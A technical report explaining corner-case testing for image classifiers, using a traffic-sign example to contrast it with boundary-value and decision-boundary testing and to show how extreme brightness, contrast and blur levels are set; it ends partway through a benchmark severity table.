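# Corner-case test generation for image classifiers

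## What a corner case is

A corner case is a situation in which two or more conditions are extreme or rare at the same time. Engineers use the term for faults that appear only when several conditions coincide. For an image classifier, a typical corner case is a very dark, low-contrast, blurred picture of a scene with few or no counterparts in the training data.

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For each image, the network outputs one score per class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A traffic-sign classifier might give 0.93 to "speed limit 30", 0.05 to "speed limit 80" and spread the rest over the other classes. A high score is weak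 evidence on unfamiliar input, even though the scores look like probabilities. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, note that image classifiers often give high-confidence answers on images unlike their training data.

Developers usually summarise a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images on which it is right. Accuracy is an average over the test set, where rare conditions are also rare, so failures in those conditions lower it only slightly. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images of traffic signs, 50 of them dark and blurred, and the classifier is right on 9,900 of the other 9,950. Its accuracy is 99.5 per cent if it is also right on all 50 dark, blurred images, and 99.0 per cent if it is wrong on all of them.

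A test set may contain no images that combine several rare conditions. Suppose one image in twenty is very dark, one in twenty is very low in contrast, one in twenty is badly blurred, and one in a hundred shows an odd scene. If these conditions were independent, all four would coincide in about one image in 800,000. The true rate is probably higher because the conditions are not independent (cameras lengthen the exposure in poor light, which causes blur). Even so, a test set of 10,000 images could easily contain none. A tester who wants to know how a classifier handles such images has to produce them.

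Which conditions are worth testing depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving and has spread to aviation. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on machine learning defines an ODD as a set of operating parameters, with the range and distribution of each. For a traffic-sign classifier, the ODD might include night driving, rain and the signs of one country, and exclude signs that snow covers completely. EASA adds that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so an ODD could include heavy rain and night driving but exclude heavy rain at night.

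Drawing up an ODD is harder than defining the term. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, starts from the premise that the ODD is central to EASA's approach but developers get no further guidance on how to define one. An auditor may well find an ODD that lists weather and time of day but gives no range for blur.

### Edges, corners and chips

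A loudspeaker is the usual illustration of the difference between an edge case and a corner case. One that distorts at full volume, whatever the other settings, has an edge-case fault, because a single setting at its extreme is enough to cause it. A loudspeaker that distorts only when the volume and bass are both fully up and the air is very humid has a corner-case fault. Testing volume, bass and humidity one at a time will never reveal it.

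The terms "edge case" and "corner case" are geometric, an extension of the "flight envelope" of an aircraft. If each setting has its own axis, the permitted combinations of values fill a box. A combination with one setting at its minimum or maximum lies on the edge of the box, and a combination with every setting at a limit lies at a corner. With n settings there are 2ⁿ corners, so three settings give eight and ten give 1,024.

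Chip makers call their version of this idea process corners. Small variations in manufacture make the transistors on some wafers faster than intended and on others slower. To find the conditions under which chips begin to fail, a manufacturer deliberately makes batches, called corner lots, with the process parameters at their extremes. It then runs the finished chips at different voltages, temperatures and clock frequencies, changing two or three of these together. Each corner has a two-letter name. The first letter gives the speed of the n-channel transistors and the second that of the p-channel transistors, the two complementary kinds in an ordinary digital circuit. In fast-fast and slow-slow chips, both kinds shift together and the logic generally still gives correct results. Engineers worry about the fast-slow and slow-fast corners, where one kind switches much sooner than the other and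 a storage element may record a wrong value.

So fast n-channel transistors do little harm when the p-channel transistors are also fast, but can do a lot of harm when they are slow. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several factors can't be predicted from their separate effects. If the effects added up, a tester could work out the result at every corner from single-factor tests, without testing the corners themselves.

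### Competing definitions

In machine learning the term has lost much of this precision. Bolte, Bär and colleagues note in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that no definition is universally accepted. Houben and colleagues find two main meanings: a rare combination of input parameter values, which is the loudspeaker sense, and an input on which the system behaves incorrectly or unexpectedly. They adopt the second. One of the tools they describe, DeepXplore, alters an image step by step until three different networks disagree about its class. The resulting image is a corner case whether it is dark, bright or ordinary. They end by suggesting that a generator might pick out promising combinations of extreme parameter values, which would use corner cases in the first sense to find corner cases in the second.

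Bolte and colleagues define a corner case more narrowly, as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera's view is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving, as is a pedestrian behaving erratically far from the car's path. A novel situation that the system can predict does not qualify either, since the car should cope with it. To measure predictability, they compare each video frame with a forecast that a network made from the preceding frames. Their approach suits a warning system in a moving car but suits a sign classifier poorly, because a single photograph has no preceding frames and their working list of relevant classes includes only people, riders and vehicles, not traffic signs.

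A more mathematical definition starts from the loss, the number that expresses how bad an answer is and that training tries to make small. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the image x belongs to class y, and ℓ(a, y) the loss from answering a when the truth is y. Let w be a weight for how much the image matters to the task, which may depend on the image, the true class and the context c. Then x is a corner case if even the best available answer a leaves a weighted expected loss above a threshold τ that the developer picks:

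min over a of Σ_y w(x, y, c) · ℓ(a, y) · p(y | x) > τ

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, and a blurred speed-limit sign is a 30 with probability 0.6 and an 80 with probability 0.4, then the best answer is 30, with an expected loss of 0.4. The weighted loss is still 0.4 if the sign is far away and has weight 1, but it rises to 2 if the sign is just ahead of the car and has weight 5. With a threshold of 1, only the near sign is a corner case, although both are equally blurred. Without the weights, the expected loss would be highest along the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another, and many images there are not especially important.

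Nobody knows p(y | x), so the developer estimates it from a model, and the set of corner cases depends on how good that model's probabilities are. The set also changes with training, because an image becomes an ordinary sample once the classifier has learned to handle it.

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues accept Bolte and colleagues' definition and sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by how complex they are to detect. The right-hand column below adds rough counterparts for traffic signs.

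| Level | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Counterpart for a traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The setting sun blinds the camera | Very high brightness |
| Domain | Piles of snow along the street, or traffic on the left | The sign designs of another country |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | A type of sign absent from the training data |
| Scene | A tree lying across the street after a storm | A fallen sign on the verge |
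| Scenario | A car changes lane without indicating | None, since a single image shows no course of events |

Sorting cases into these levels gives a useful checklist of what can go wrong, but the levels don't show how many conditions occur together. One domain-level example, a dark, rainy street with heavy oncoming traffic, combines three difficulties. The cases don't have to be rare either. The scene-level examples include the evening rush-hour jam, and the scenario-level examples include overtaking a cyclist.

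EASA's definition is closest to the older engineering sense. In the glossary of Issue 02, an edge case is a situation that occurs rarely with respect to a given parameter of the ODD. A corner case involves at least two parameters and occurs rarely on all of them. "Rarely" means that the value has low representation in the distribution for that parameter. A corner case outside the ODD is called an "infeasible corner case", and a value beyond the range of at least one parameter is an outlier. The wording may change, since EASA (2026) put a Proposed Issue 03 out for comment until 12 August.

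EASA's criterion is frequency, whereas the loudspeaker example uses extremity. Cases that meet one criterion usually meet the other, but not always. For a fleet of lorries that drive only at night, very low brightness is extreme because it lies at the end of the range, but it is too common to be an edge case in EASA's sense. A road sign standing in flood water is rare, but it can't be called extreme because there is no scale on which to place such a scene.

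From here on, an edge case is a condition in which one factor is extreme or rare, and a corner case is a condition in which two or more factors are extreme or rare at once. This broadens EASA's definition to include extreme values that are common. This report uses it instead of a failure-based definition because a tester can list the combinations before running the classifier, and can reuse the list on another classifier or a later version. If "corner case" meant an input that the classifier gets wrong, the list would exist only after the test and would change with every retraining, and the failure rate on corner cases would be 100 per cent by definition.

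Under this definition, many corner cases will be harmless, and some failures will involve no corner case. For example, a detector may mistake a person printed on a car's advertising banner for a real pedestrian even in good light and perfect focus.

### The running example

For example, a classifier might receive a photograph containing one traffic sign and name the type of sign. The tester deliberately varies four things, called factors. Three of them, brightness, contrast and sharpness, are features, a term that is used more broadly in machine learning but here means only factors that a program can measure from the pixels. Each feature has three levels: low, nominal (the ordinary condition) and high. Low sharpness means heavy blur.

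The fourth factor is the scene, which has six levels and no natural order. The ordinary scene is a sign on a post at the roadside. The other five are unlikely, meaning that they could occur but are rare in the training data or in use. They are a sign on the back of a moving lorry, a sign standing in flood water, a fallen sign on the verge, a sign in front of a mural full of coloured discs, and a sign beside an ice road across a frozen lake. The correct answer is always the type of sign, so a 50 sign on a lorry should be classified as a 50 sign whether or not the driver behind has to obey it.

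A combination is one level for every factor, and the tester runs the classifier on a set of images for each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 162 combinations:

| Factors extreme or rare | Ordinary scene | Unlikely scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One (edge cases) | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Two | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Three | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Four | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All combinations | 27 | 135 | 162 |

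By the definition above, 150 of the 162 combinations are corner cases. The proportion is this high because the tester built the grid with two extreme levels out of three for each feature and five unlikely scenes out of six. It doesn't reflect how often the conditions occur on the road, where the single all-nominal combination may well account for most images.

The 40 cases in the last column of the four-factor row matter most in what follows. Each combines one of the five unlikely scenes with one of the eight corners of the brightness-contrast-sharpness box, where every feature is at an extreme (2 × 2 × 2 × 5). Only five of them are the dark, flat, blurred images that "bad conditions" brings to mind. The other 35 have at least one feature at its high level. For example, a reflective sign in the headlamps at night can give an image that is very dark overall and very high in contrast. These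 35 need testing too, because in chips the mixed corners are the troublesome ones, and without testing there is no reason to assume that a classifier is different.

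## How corner-case testing differs from boundary-value testing

Boundary-value testing is a standard technique that checks a program at and just beside the limits of an input's specified range. It relies on assumptions about how programmers make mistakes, and most of these don't hold for a classifier that learned its behaviour from examples. An auditor could easily mistake it for corner-case testing because both use extreme values.

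### One input

Boundary-value testing builds on equivalence partitioning, which divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the introductory syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, explains that one test per group is enough because if one value reveals a defect, any other value from the same group should reveal it too.

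*Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) gives the example of a registration form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. The lengths fall into three partitions: too short (0 to 5), valid (6 to 15) and too long (16 or more). Equivalence partitioning needs one test from each, say lengths 3, 10 and 20. Boundary-value testing uses the smallest and largest value of each partition, which are 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16 (the last partition has no largest value). A stricter version adds the neighbours of these values, giving ten tests: 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 15, 16 and 17.

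Testing lengths 3, 10 and 20 would miss a very common mistake. The correct check for a short name is "length < 6". If the programmer types "length ≤ 6", the form wrongly rejects names of exactly six characters but handles every other length correctly, so only a test at 6 finds the error. *Boundary Value Testing* (2011), a set of York University lecture slides, gives two reasons errors gather at limits: people confuse < with ≤, and they miscount by one, as when they forget that a fence with ten rails needs eleven posts.

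Hamburg and Roman list ten ways to write the check with a wrong comparison operator. Tests at lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of them. They miss "length = 5", which lets through names of four characters or fewer, and "length ≠ 6", which rejects names of seven or more. Adding tests at 4 and 7 catches both.

Boundaries are harder to find in real programs than in the login form, where the specification states the limits and the code must contain a comparison at each one. According to *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), testers have no clear and objective method for finding the partitions or the boundaries between them, and studies have not clearly established how well the technique works.

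### Several inputs

When a program has several inputs, boundary-value testing usually varies one at a time. In *Software Testing*, Jorgensen and DeVries (2021) give each input five values: the minimum, just above the minimum, a nominal value, just below the maximum, and the maximum. The tester tries each value of one input while keeping the others nominal. Each of the n inputs adds four tests, and one more test sets every input to its nominal value, for a total of 4n + 1 tests.

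This scheme depends on the single-fault assumption, which is that failures rarely result from two or more faults occurring together. Worst-case boundary testing drops this assumption and tests every combination of the five values, which takes 5ⁿ tests for n variables. Jorgensen and DeVries take the idea from electronic circuit analysis, so it is closely related to the process corners used by chip makers.

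| Scheme | Tests for n inputs | n = 3 | n = 10 | Corners included when n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 4n + 1 | 13 | 41 | 0 of 8 |
| Worst-case boundary testing | 5ⁿ | 125 | 9,765,625 | 8 of 8 |
| Corners only | 2ⁿ | 8 | 1,024 | 8 of 8 |

The 13 one-at-a-time tests would miss the loudspeaker's corner-case fault. The 125 worst-case tests would catch it, but York University warns that worst-case testing often produces many tests with little power to find bugs, because the bugs are few compared with the tests. Jorgensen and DeVries think it best suited to physical variables that interact a great deal, in systems where failure has extremely serious consequences. A traffic-sign classifier in poor light fits that description, and worst-case boundary testing is the classical method closest to corner-case testing.

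Boundary-value testing does not account for unlikely scenes, because it derives tests only from the limits of the input ranges, whatever the inputs mean. Jorgensen and DeVries give the example of a program that returns the next calendar date, where the boundary tests for day, month and year put very little stress on February and leap years. Similarly, the limits of brightness, contrast and sharpness would not lead a tester to try an image of a sign beside an ice road.

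Boundary-value testing also ignores likelihood, giving all 125 combinations equal weight whether drivers meet them every night or never. For vans that drive at midday and midnight but hardly ever at dusk, medium brightness is rare, yet a boundary tester would use it as the nominal value.

Worst-case boundary testing would not be a good corner-case test even if a tester added the six scenes by hand. Five values for each of three features in six scenes give 750 combinations, compared with 162 in the running example. Each of the 588 extra combinations has at least one feature just inside a limit. Those values are useful if a programmer may have confused < with ≤, but there is little reason to expect a neural network to behave differently there.

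### What does not carry over to a classifier

Suppose the ODD allows an average brightness from 40 to 220, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A boundary-value tester would try 39, 40 and 41, but these would be nearly the same test, because no line of code in the network changes its behaviour at 40. The network computes its answer from a very large number of learned weights, and Riccio and Tonella (2020) point out in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* that nobody can break its behaviour down into logical conditions. As the light fades, the classifier might start to misread one photograph at brightness 63 and another at 22.

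The correct answer doesn't change at 40 either, since a 50 sign is still a 50 sign in the dark. Hamburg and Roman describe a similar difficulty in ordinary software. A bank charges 1 per cent of each trade, with a minimum of €1, so the fee should switch from the minimum to the percentage at €100. But after rounding, both rules give a fee of €1.00 at €100.00 and at €100.01, so tests there can't show whether the programmer put the switch in the right place. They test at €99.49 and €100.50 instead, where the two rules give different fees. Moving the tests doesn't help with brightness, because the correct answer is the same across the whole range.

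The tester largely chooses the limits. Brightness has hard limits at 0 and 255, but an image with an average brightness of 0 is completely black, so the sign can't be seen. Useful limits have to lie inside that range, and their position affects the result, since a classifier that does well at 40 may do badly at 20. A report that the classifier "passed at minimum brightness" therefore means little unless it gives the minimum.

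Jorgensen and DeVries rule out every form of boundary-value testing for unordered sets such as car colours and football teams. The six scenes also have no order, so none of them is at a limit or next to another.

Equivalence partitioning allows unordered groups, so a tester could treat each scene as a partition. For several sets of partitions, the simplest rule in the ISTQB syllabus is Each Choice coverage, which requires every partition to appear in at least one test. Six well-chosen tests would satisfy it for the traffic-sign example, since no factor has more than six levels, but 156 of the 162 combinations would go untested. Covering arrays are a stronger version of the idea. The assumption that one test per partition is enough also fails, because a classifier may read one 50 sign in flood water correctly and misread the next. Each combination in the running example therefore has a set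 of images.

Boundary-value testing is still the right method for the ordinary code around the classifier. For example, a sign-reading system might include a check that rejects images with a brightness below 40 before they reach the network. A programmer wrote that comparison and may have got it wrong, so the values to test are 39, 40 and 41.

### The decision boundary

Researchers who test neural networks often use "boundary testing" differently, to mean searching for inputs near the decision boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2024) defines these as inputs to which the classifier gives equal or nearly equal probabilities for several classes. For example, a photograph might score 0.49 for "speed limit 30" and 0.48 for "speed limit 80". The decision boundary results from training and isn't in any specification, so testers can only find it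 by running the classifier.

Work on ordinary software has moved in a similar direction. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) uses distance functions to detect candidate boundaries in programs whose specification is incomplete or missing. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* describes a method for choosing boundary tests and an extension that uses machine learning to estimate the boundary.

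DeepJanus, the tool that Riccio and Tonella built, looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it doesn't. For handwritten digits it works as follows:

1. It takes a digit that the classifier gets right and converts the image into a set of smooth curves.
2. It makes two copies and moves one of the points that control the curves in one copy, which changes the shape slightly.
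3. It runs the classifier on both copies and gives each a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.
4. It multiplies the two margins. A negative product, such as 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, means that the pair straddles the decision boundary.
5. It keeps changing the most promising pairs over many rounds, favouring those whose two members are close together and which differ from the pairs already found.

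Because the two images are so similar, the misclassified image is usually still close to a valid one. To check this, Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 misclassified digits from each of two classifiers, one 99.11 per cent accurate on ordinary test images and the other 84.34 per cent. People recognised 69 of the 90 digits from the better classifier and 82 from the worse one. The difference fits the idea that a good classifier fails mainly where people also struggle. However, only one person judged each image, and 69 readable digits out of 90 is still a lot of genuine mistakes.

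Their experiment with a simulated self-driving car showed a sharper contrast. They counted a road as valid if its tightest bend met American highway guidelines. Of the 142 roads where the better-trained car began to leave its lane, 1 was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse-trained car.

A few curves can describe a digit, but nobody has an equally simple description of a street scene. A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, can instead learn such a description from examples. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes the pair as an encoder E, which compresses an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder D, which turns the vector back into an image. The networks are trained to reconstruct images accurately and to keep the latent vectors close to a simple distribution, usually a normal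 one. As a result, small changes to a vector tend to change the image gradually.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, show the advantage of changing an image's latent vector instead of its pixels. Averaging the pixels of a 7 and a 9 lays one digit over the other, while averaging their latent vectors and decoding the result, D(½E(7) + ½E(9)), produces what looks like a single digit with a shape between the two. Their tool, SINVAD, starts from a real image and makes random changes to its latent vector. It discards every candidate that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged and prefers those closest to the original among the rest, so the search ends just across the decision boundary. For the digits it produced, the average gap between the two highest class probabilities was 0.064, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images.

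Later tools choose the direction of the search. Mimicry, from Weißl and colleagues, blends the features of the original image with those of the classifier's second-ranked class. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses a binary search to find the amount of blending. The tool tries a blend, checks whether the classifier's prediction has changed, and keeps halving the interval that contains the change. If the blended image is still similar enough to the original when the prediction changes, the tool records the original and blended images as a pair.

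### Near the boundary or at the extreme

An image can be near a decision boundary without being extreme. Kang and colleagues asked about 300 people to rate, from one to five, how strongly each generated digit resembled each of the two classes on either side of the boundary. The two ratings summed to 6.12 on average, compared with 6.24 for real digits, a difference that was not statistically significant. People found the generated digits about as acceptable as real ones but harder to assign to one class. The generated digits were near the boundary because their shapes were ambiguous, not because they were dark or blurred. A clean, well-lit road sign could be just as close to a boundary if a scratch made its 3 look like an 8.

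An extreme image may also be far from any decision boundary. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier confidently labelled a noise-like image "cheetah". Similarly, a nearly black photograph of a 30 sign in flood water might score 0.97 for "speed limit 80". A search that starts from correctly classified images and stops at the nearest change of answer would probably never reach it. Such an image matters more than most to an auditor, because a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would accept the wrong label.

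Corner-case and boundary-value testing overlap when a tester changes one image gradually. If the classifier labels a sign correctly at brightness 120 and incorrectly at 20, its output must change somewhere in between, and a binary search can find a point where it does. If the label is correct at both settings, there is no known change for a binary search to locate, although the classifier may still fail at some brightness between them.

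Decision-boundary tests are also good at showing which classes a classifier tends to confuse. Kang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training images for three pairs of digits, then counted how often their search could turn one digit of a pair into the other. With up to 10 per cent of the labels mixed, the search's success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mislabelling (0.877) than the error rate on ordinary test images did (0.525).

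The terms vary in this literature too. Riccio and Tonella call the failing input in a DeepJanus pair a corner case, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* describes images from tools like SINVAD as edge cases, whether or not their conditions are extreme or rare.

| | Boundary-value testing | Decision-boundary testing | Corner-case testing |
|---|---|---|---|
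| What the tester varies | Values at and beside specified limits, usually for one input at a time | Any property of the image that the tool can change, until the classifier's answer changes | Two or more factors at once, each at an extreme or rare level |
| Presumed fault | A wrong or missing comparison in the code | A boundary between two classes that training put in the wrong place | Poor performance when difficult conditions coincide, often through an interaction |
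| What a pass means | The code behaves as specified at the tested limits | Where the answer changes, people also find the images ambiguous or unreadable | The classifier was right often enough on the images tested for each combination |
| What a failure means | The code contains an error that a programmer can find and correct | A small change makes the classifier misread an image that people can still read | The classifier is unreliable under that combination, for a reason still to be found |
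| When to use it | For input checks, thresholds and other ordinary code around the classifier | To compare two classifiers, or to find classes that one classifier confuses | To check how the classifier copes with bad conditions that the ODD allows |

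## Setting extreme values of brightness, contrast and sharpness

A tester has to turn words like "very dark" into numbers. The number can be a measurement of the finished image, such as its average brightness, or a setting of the operation that produces it, such as subtracting 80 from every pixel. The same setting gives different measurements on different photographs, so a test plan needs both numbers.

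### Measurements

The measurements below use luminance, a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values that approximates how bright the pixel looks to a person:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Like the colour values, Y runs from 0 to 255. The brightness of an image with N pixels is its mean luminance μ. Its contrast is the root-mean-square (RMS) contrast C, which is the standard deviation of the luminance:

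μ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

C = √[ (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − μ)² ]

A uniformly grey image has C = 0, and an image that is half black and half white has the highest possible value, 127.5.

Sharpness depends on how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. A common measure starts from the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with the four around it:

L(x, y) = Y(x+1, y) + Y(x−1, y) + Y(x, y+1) + Y(x, y−1) − 4Y(x, y)

The sharpness S is the variance of L over the image. Where luminance jumps from 50 to 200 between two neighbouring pixels, L reaches 150. If blur spreads the same jump over five steps of 30, L never exceeds 30, so S falls.

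S also depends on scene content and noise, as well as focus. The mural of coloured discs has far more edges than the ice road, so it scores higher through the same lens. Noise also raises S, so a speckled night photograph can score higher than a clean one. For noisy images, the width of the sign's edges is a safer measure of sharpness.

The remaining features can also be measured in other ways. Heller and Gurung (2022), in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, note that perceived brightness can be measured in many ways, so a test report should name the measure it uses. It should also state which area of the image was measured. On the ice road, snow may raise the mean luminance of the whole photograph to 220 while the sign is in shadow at 60. For a sign classifier, measurements from a box drawn around the sign are usually more informative.

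### Operations

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2018), a tool for testing self-driving networks, changes brightness by adding a constant b to every pixel value and contrast by multiplying every pixel value by a constant a. Any result below 0 or above 255 must be clipped to the nearest limit.

For low sharpness, a Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel u columns and v rows away gets a weight proportional to exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²), so a larger σ gives a stronger blur. For high sharpness, unsharp masking adds back k times the detail that a blur G would remove:

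Y′ = Y + k (Y − G(Y))

This exaggerates existing edges and can leave halos around them, but it can't recover detail that the camera never captured.

The table gives the effect of each operation on the three measurements, provided that no pixel needs clipping.

| Operation | Brightness μ | Contrast C | Sharpness S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add b | μ + b | C | S |
| Multiply by a | aμ | aC | a²S |
| Multiply by a around the mean | μ | aC | a²S |
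| Gaussian blur | Almost unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Unsharp masking | Almost unchanged | Rises | Rises |

Multiplying every pixel value Y by a constant a changes brightness, contrast and sharpness together. With a = 0.5, brightness and contrast C halve and sharpness S drops to a quarter, even though the image has not been blurred. A tester can change contrast without changing brightness by scaling each pixel's difference from the image mean μ, using Y′ = μ + a(Y − μ). Dividing S by C² gives a sharpness measure that changing the contrast does not affect.

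Operations with the same name can change an image differently. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a brightness change that adds a constant to each pixel's "value", the largest of its three colour values. For example, a red pixel (200, 0, 0) on the rim of a sign has luminance 60. Adding half the scale to its value gives (255, 0, 0), which is still pure red, with luminance 76. Adding the same amount to each colour instead gives (255, 128, 128), a pink with luminance 166. These are quite different tests because colour helps to identify signs.

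### From setting to result

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) points out that brightening a bright image makes objects harder to see, while brightening a dark one makes them easier to see. Adding 60 to every pixel raises the mean of a dark photograph from 60 to 120, which is ordinary, but turns much of a photograph with a mean of 200 pure white. The effect of blur similarly depends on an object's size in the image. A Gaussian blur with σ = 4 barely affects the digits on a sign 400 pixels wide, but it can merge them on a sign 30 pixels wide.

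For brightness and contrast, the tester can work backwards from the result. To reach a target mean μ* and a target contrast C*, multiply first and then add:

a = C*/C  and  b = μ* − aμ

Suppose a photograph has μ = 120 and C = 50, and the tester wants it dark and low in contrast, with μ* = 40 and C* = 10. Then a = 0.2 and b = 16. White becomes 67 and black becomes 16, so no pixel needs clipping and the result has the target brightness and contrast. Blur has no such formula, but a program can try values of σ until the image reaches the target sharpness.

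A dark image with high contrast is harder to produce. For μ* = 40 and C* = 70, the formulas give a = 1.4 and b = −128, which turns every pixel below 92 black. After clipping, the mean is higher than 40 and the contrast is lower than 70, so the tester has to adjust a and b and measure again.

Some combinations of brightness and contrast are impossible. Because luminance stays between 0 and 255, the contrast of an image with mean luminance μ can't exceed √(μ(255 − μ)). This limit is 93 at a mean of 40 and 88 at a mean of 220, so a grid that set high contrast at 90 and high brightness at 220 would contain corners that no image could match.

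### Where to put the extremes

If vehicles already record images, the tester can measure every sign in the recordings and set the low level at the 1st percentile and the high level at the 99th. These levels reflect actual use, including any processing by the camera's software, and they fit EASA's definition of corner cases by rarity. However, they are unreliable if the recordings miss some conditions, as recordings made only in June would miss dark winter afternoons. Values beyond the two levels also remain untested. In a fleet that photographs 10,000 signs a day, 100 of them are darker than the low level.

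Heller and Gurung use percentiles for another purpose. They flag an image if the system's performance on it is below the 10th percentile for images of that brightness. They don't count a dark image as a corner case if the system performs as poorly on it as expected for an image that dark. Their rule is good at finding unexpectedly poor performance, but it needs test results, so it can't set the levels beforehand.

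Camera and sensor limits can help set extreme values where recordings are scarce. If the longest exposure is 20 milliseconds and the image of a sign crosses the sensor at 400 pixels a second, the smear is 8 pixels long, even if no vehicle has recorded one like it. The physics also determines the kind of blur. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) distinguish defocus, which depends on aperture, depth and focus, from motion blur, which depends on movement during the exposure, and from the smoothing that a camera's software adds. They warn that a detector that works on Gaussian blur may still fail on the others. However, this approach requires detailed knowledge of the camera, and the harshest conditions are expensive to stage.

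Yu and Li try to avoid that expense in *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*. They wanted to know how a stop-sign detector performs when the camera is very hot. Their method trains one network to turn room-temperature images into high-temperature ones and another to do the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which forces the generators to improve. An image that passes through both generators must also roughly match the original, which stops a generator from producing nearly the same hot image for every input. The training doesn't need pictures of the same scene at both temperatures.

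Yu and Li compared three test sets: 164,000 high-temperature images as the reference, 2,000 of them alone, and 2,000 plus 162,000 synthetic images. A false alarm must pass all three of the detector's stages.

| Test set | False positives, first stage | False positives, all stages |
|---|---|---|
| 164,000 reference images | 14.67% | 5.51 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 reference images | 5.60% | 0 |
| 2,000 reference and 162,000 synthetic images | 14.76% | 3.72 in 10,000 |

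With only the 2,000 images, a tester would have reported no false alarms. The synthetic images revealed some, but still understated the overall rate by about a third. The detection rate for real stop signs was 93.64 per cent on every set. The reference images came from a physical model of heat, so the experiment shows that the networks can imitate that model, but not whether they can imitate a hot camera.

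### What people can still recognise

A tester can also set the extreme at the point where people begin to fail to recognize what an image shows. Hu and colleagues measured this point for eight kinds of change, with about 2,000 participants. They scored each altered image as 1 minus its visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard estimate of how much of the original picture survives. A score of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means the loss of all visual information. For each kind of change, they took 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and showed each image to five people for 200 milliseconds. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The participants only had to decide whether there was a car in the picture.

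The tolerated range ends where accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the originals. Hu and colleagues found that for ordinary photographs it ended at 0.87 for brightness, 0.77 for contrast and 0.98 for defocus blur, although a worked example in their paper puts brightness at 0.8. They also found where people's answers stopped matching those for the originals, which for contrast was 0.28 rather than 0.77. The tester's choice of criterion can therefore matter more than the experiment's precision.

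*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 kinds of change, 16 classes of object and 7,718 participants. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply past a turning point. An extreme level is well placed just before this point, where the image is badly degraded but most people can still name the object. Human results for five kinds of blur, including Gaussian and defocus, were statistically indistinguishable, so a tester could reuse one experiment for all five.

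This method is appealing because it is reasonable to expect a classifier to read a sign that people can still read. But the published thresholds don't carry over to traffic signs. Hu and colleagues stress that they hold for one task and one kind of image. On a set of much smaller pictures, the contrast threshold was 0.63 instead of 0.77. Telling a 30 from an 80 probably needs more detail than spotting a car, so the sign thresholds may well be lower. A new experiment would take little time compared with labelling training data, since 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds each take about 17 minutes of viewing.

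The scale also fails to measure some high levels. VIF can exceed 1 when a change improves the picture, and Hu and colleagues count such a change as zero. A moderate increase in contrast may therefore count as no change, even if it is unusual for the classifier.

Image classifiers can exceed human limits. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the three best networks were more accurate than people under heavy Gaussian noise, beyond 0.85 on the scale.

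### Benchmark severity levels

The easiest option is to copy the levels of a published benchmark. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, one at a time, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. The table gives the settings for photographs of ordinary size, taken from the copy of the ImageNet-C code in the software library yamle. The last column comes from *DistortBench* (2026), which uses levels that an earlier research team adjusted by hand so that perceived quality would fall in roughly even steps.

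| Severity | Brightness, added to value (0 to 1) | Contrast, multiplier around the mean | Gaussian blur σ, ImageNet-C | Gaussian blur σ, *DistortBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
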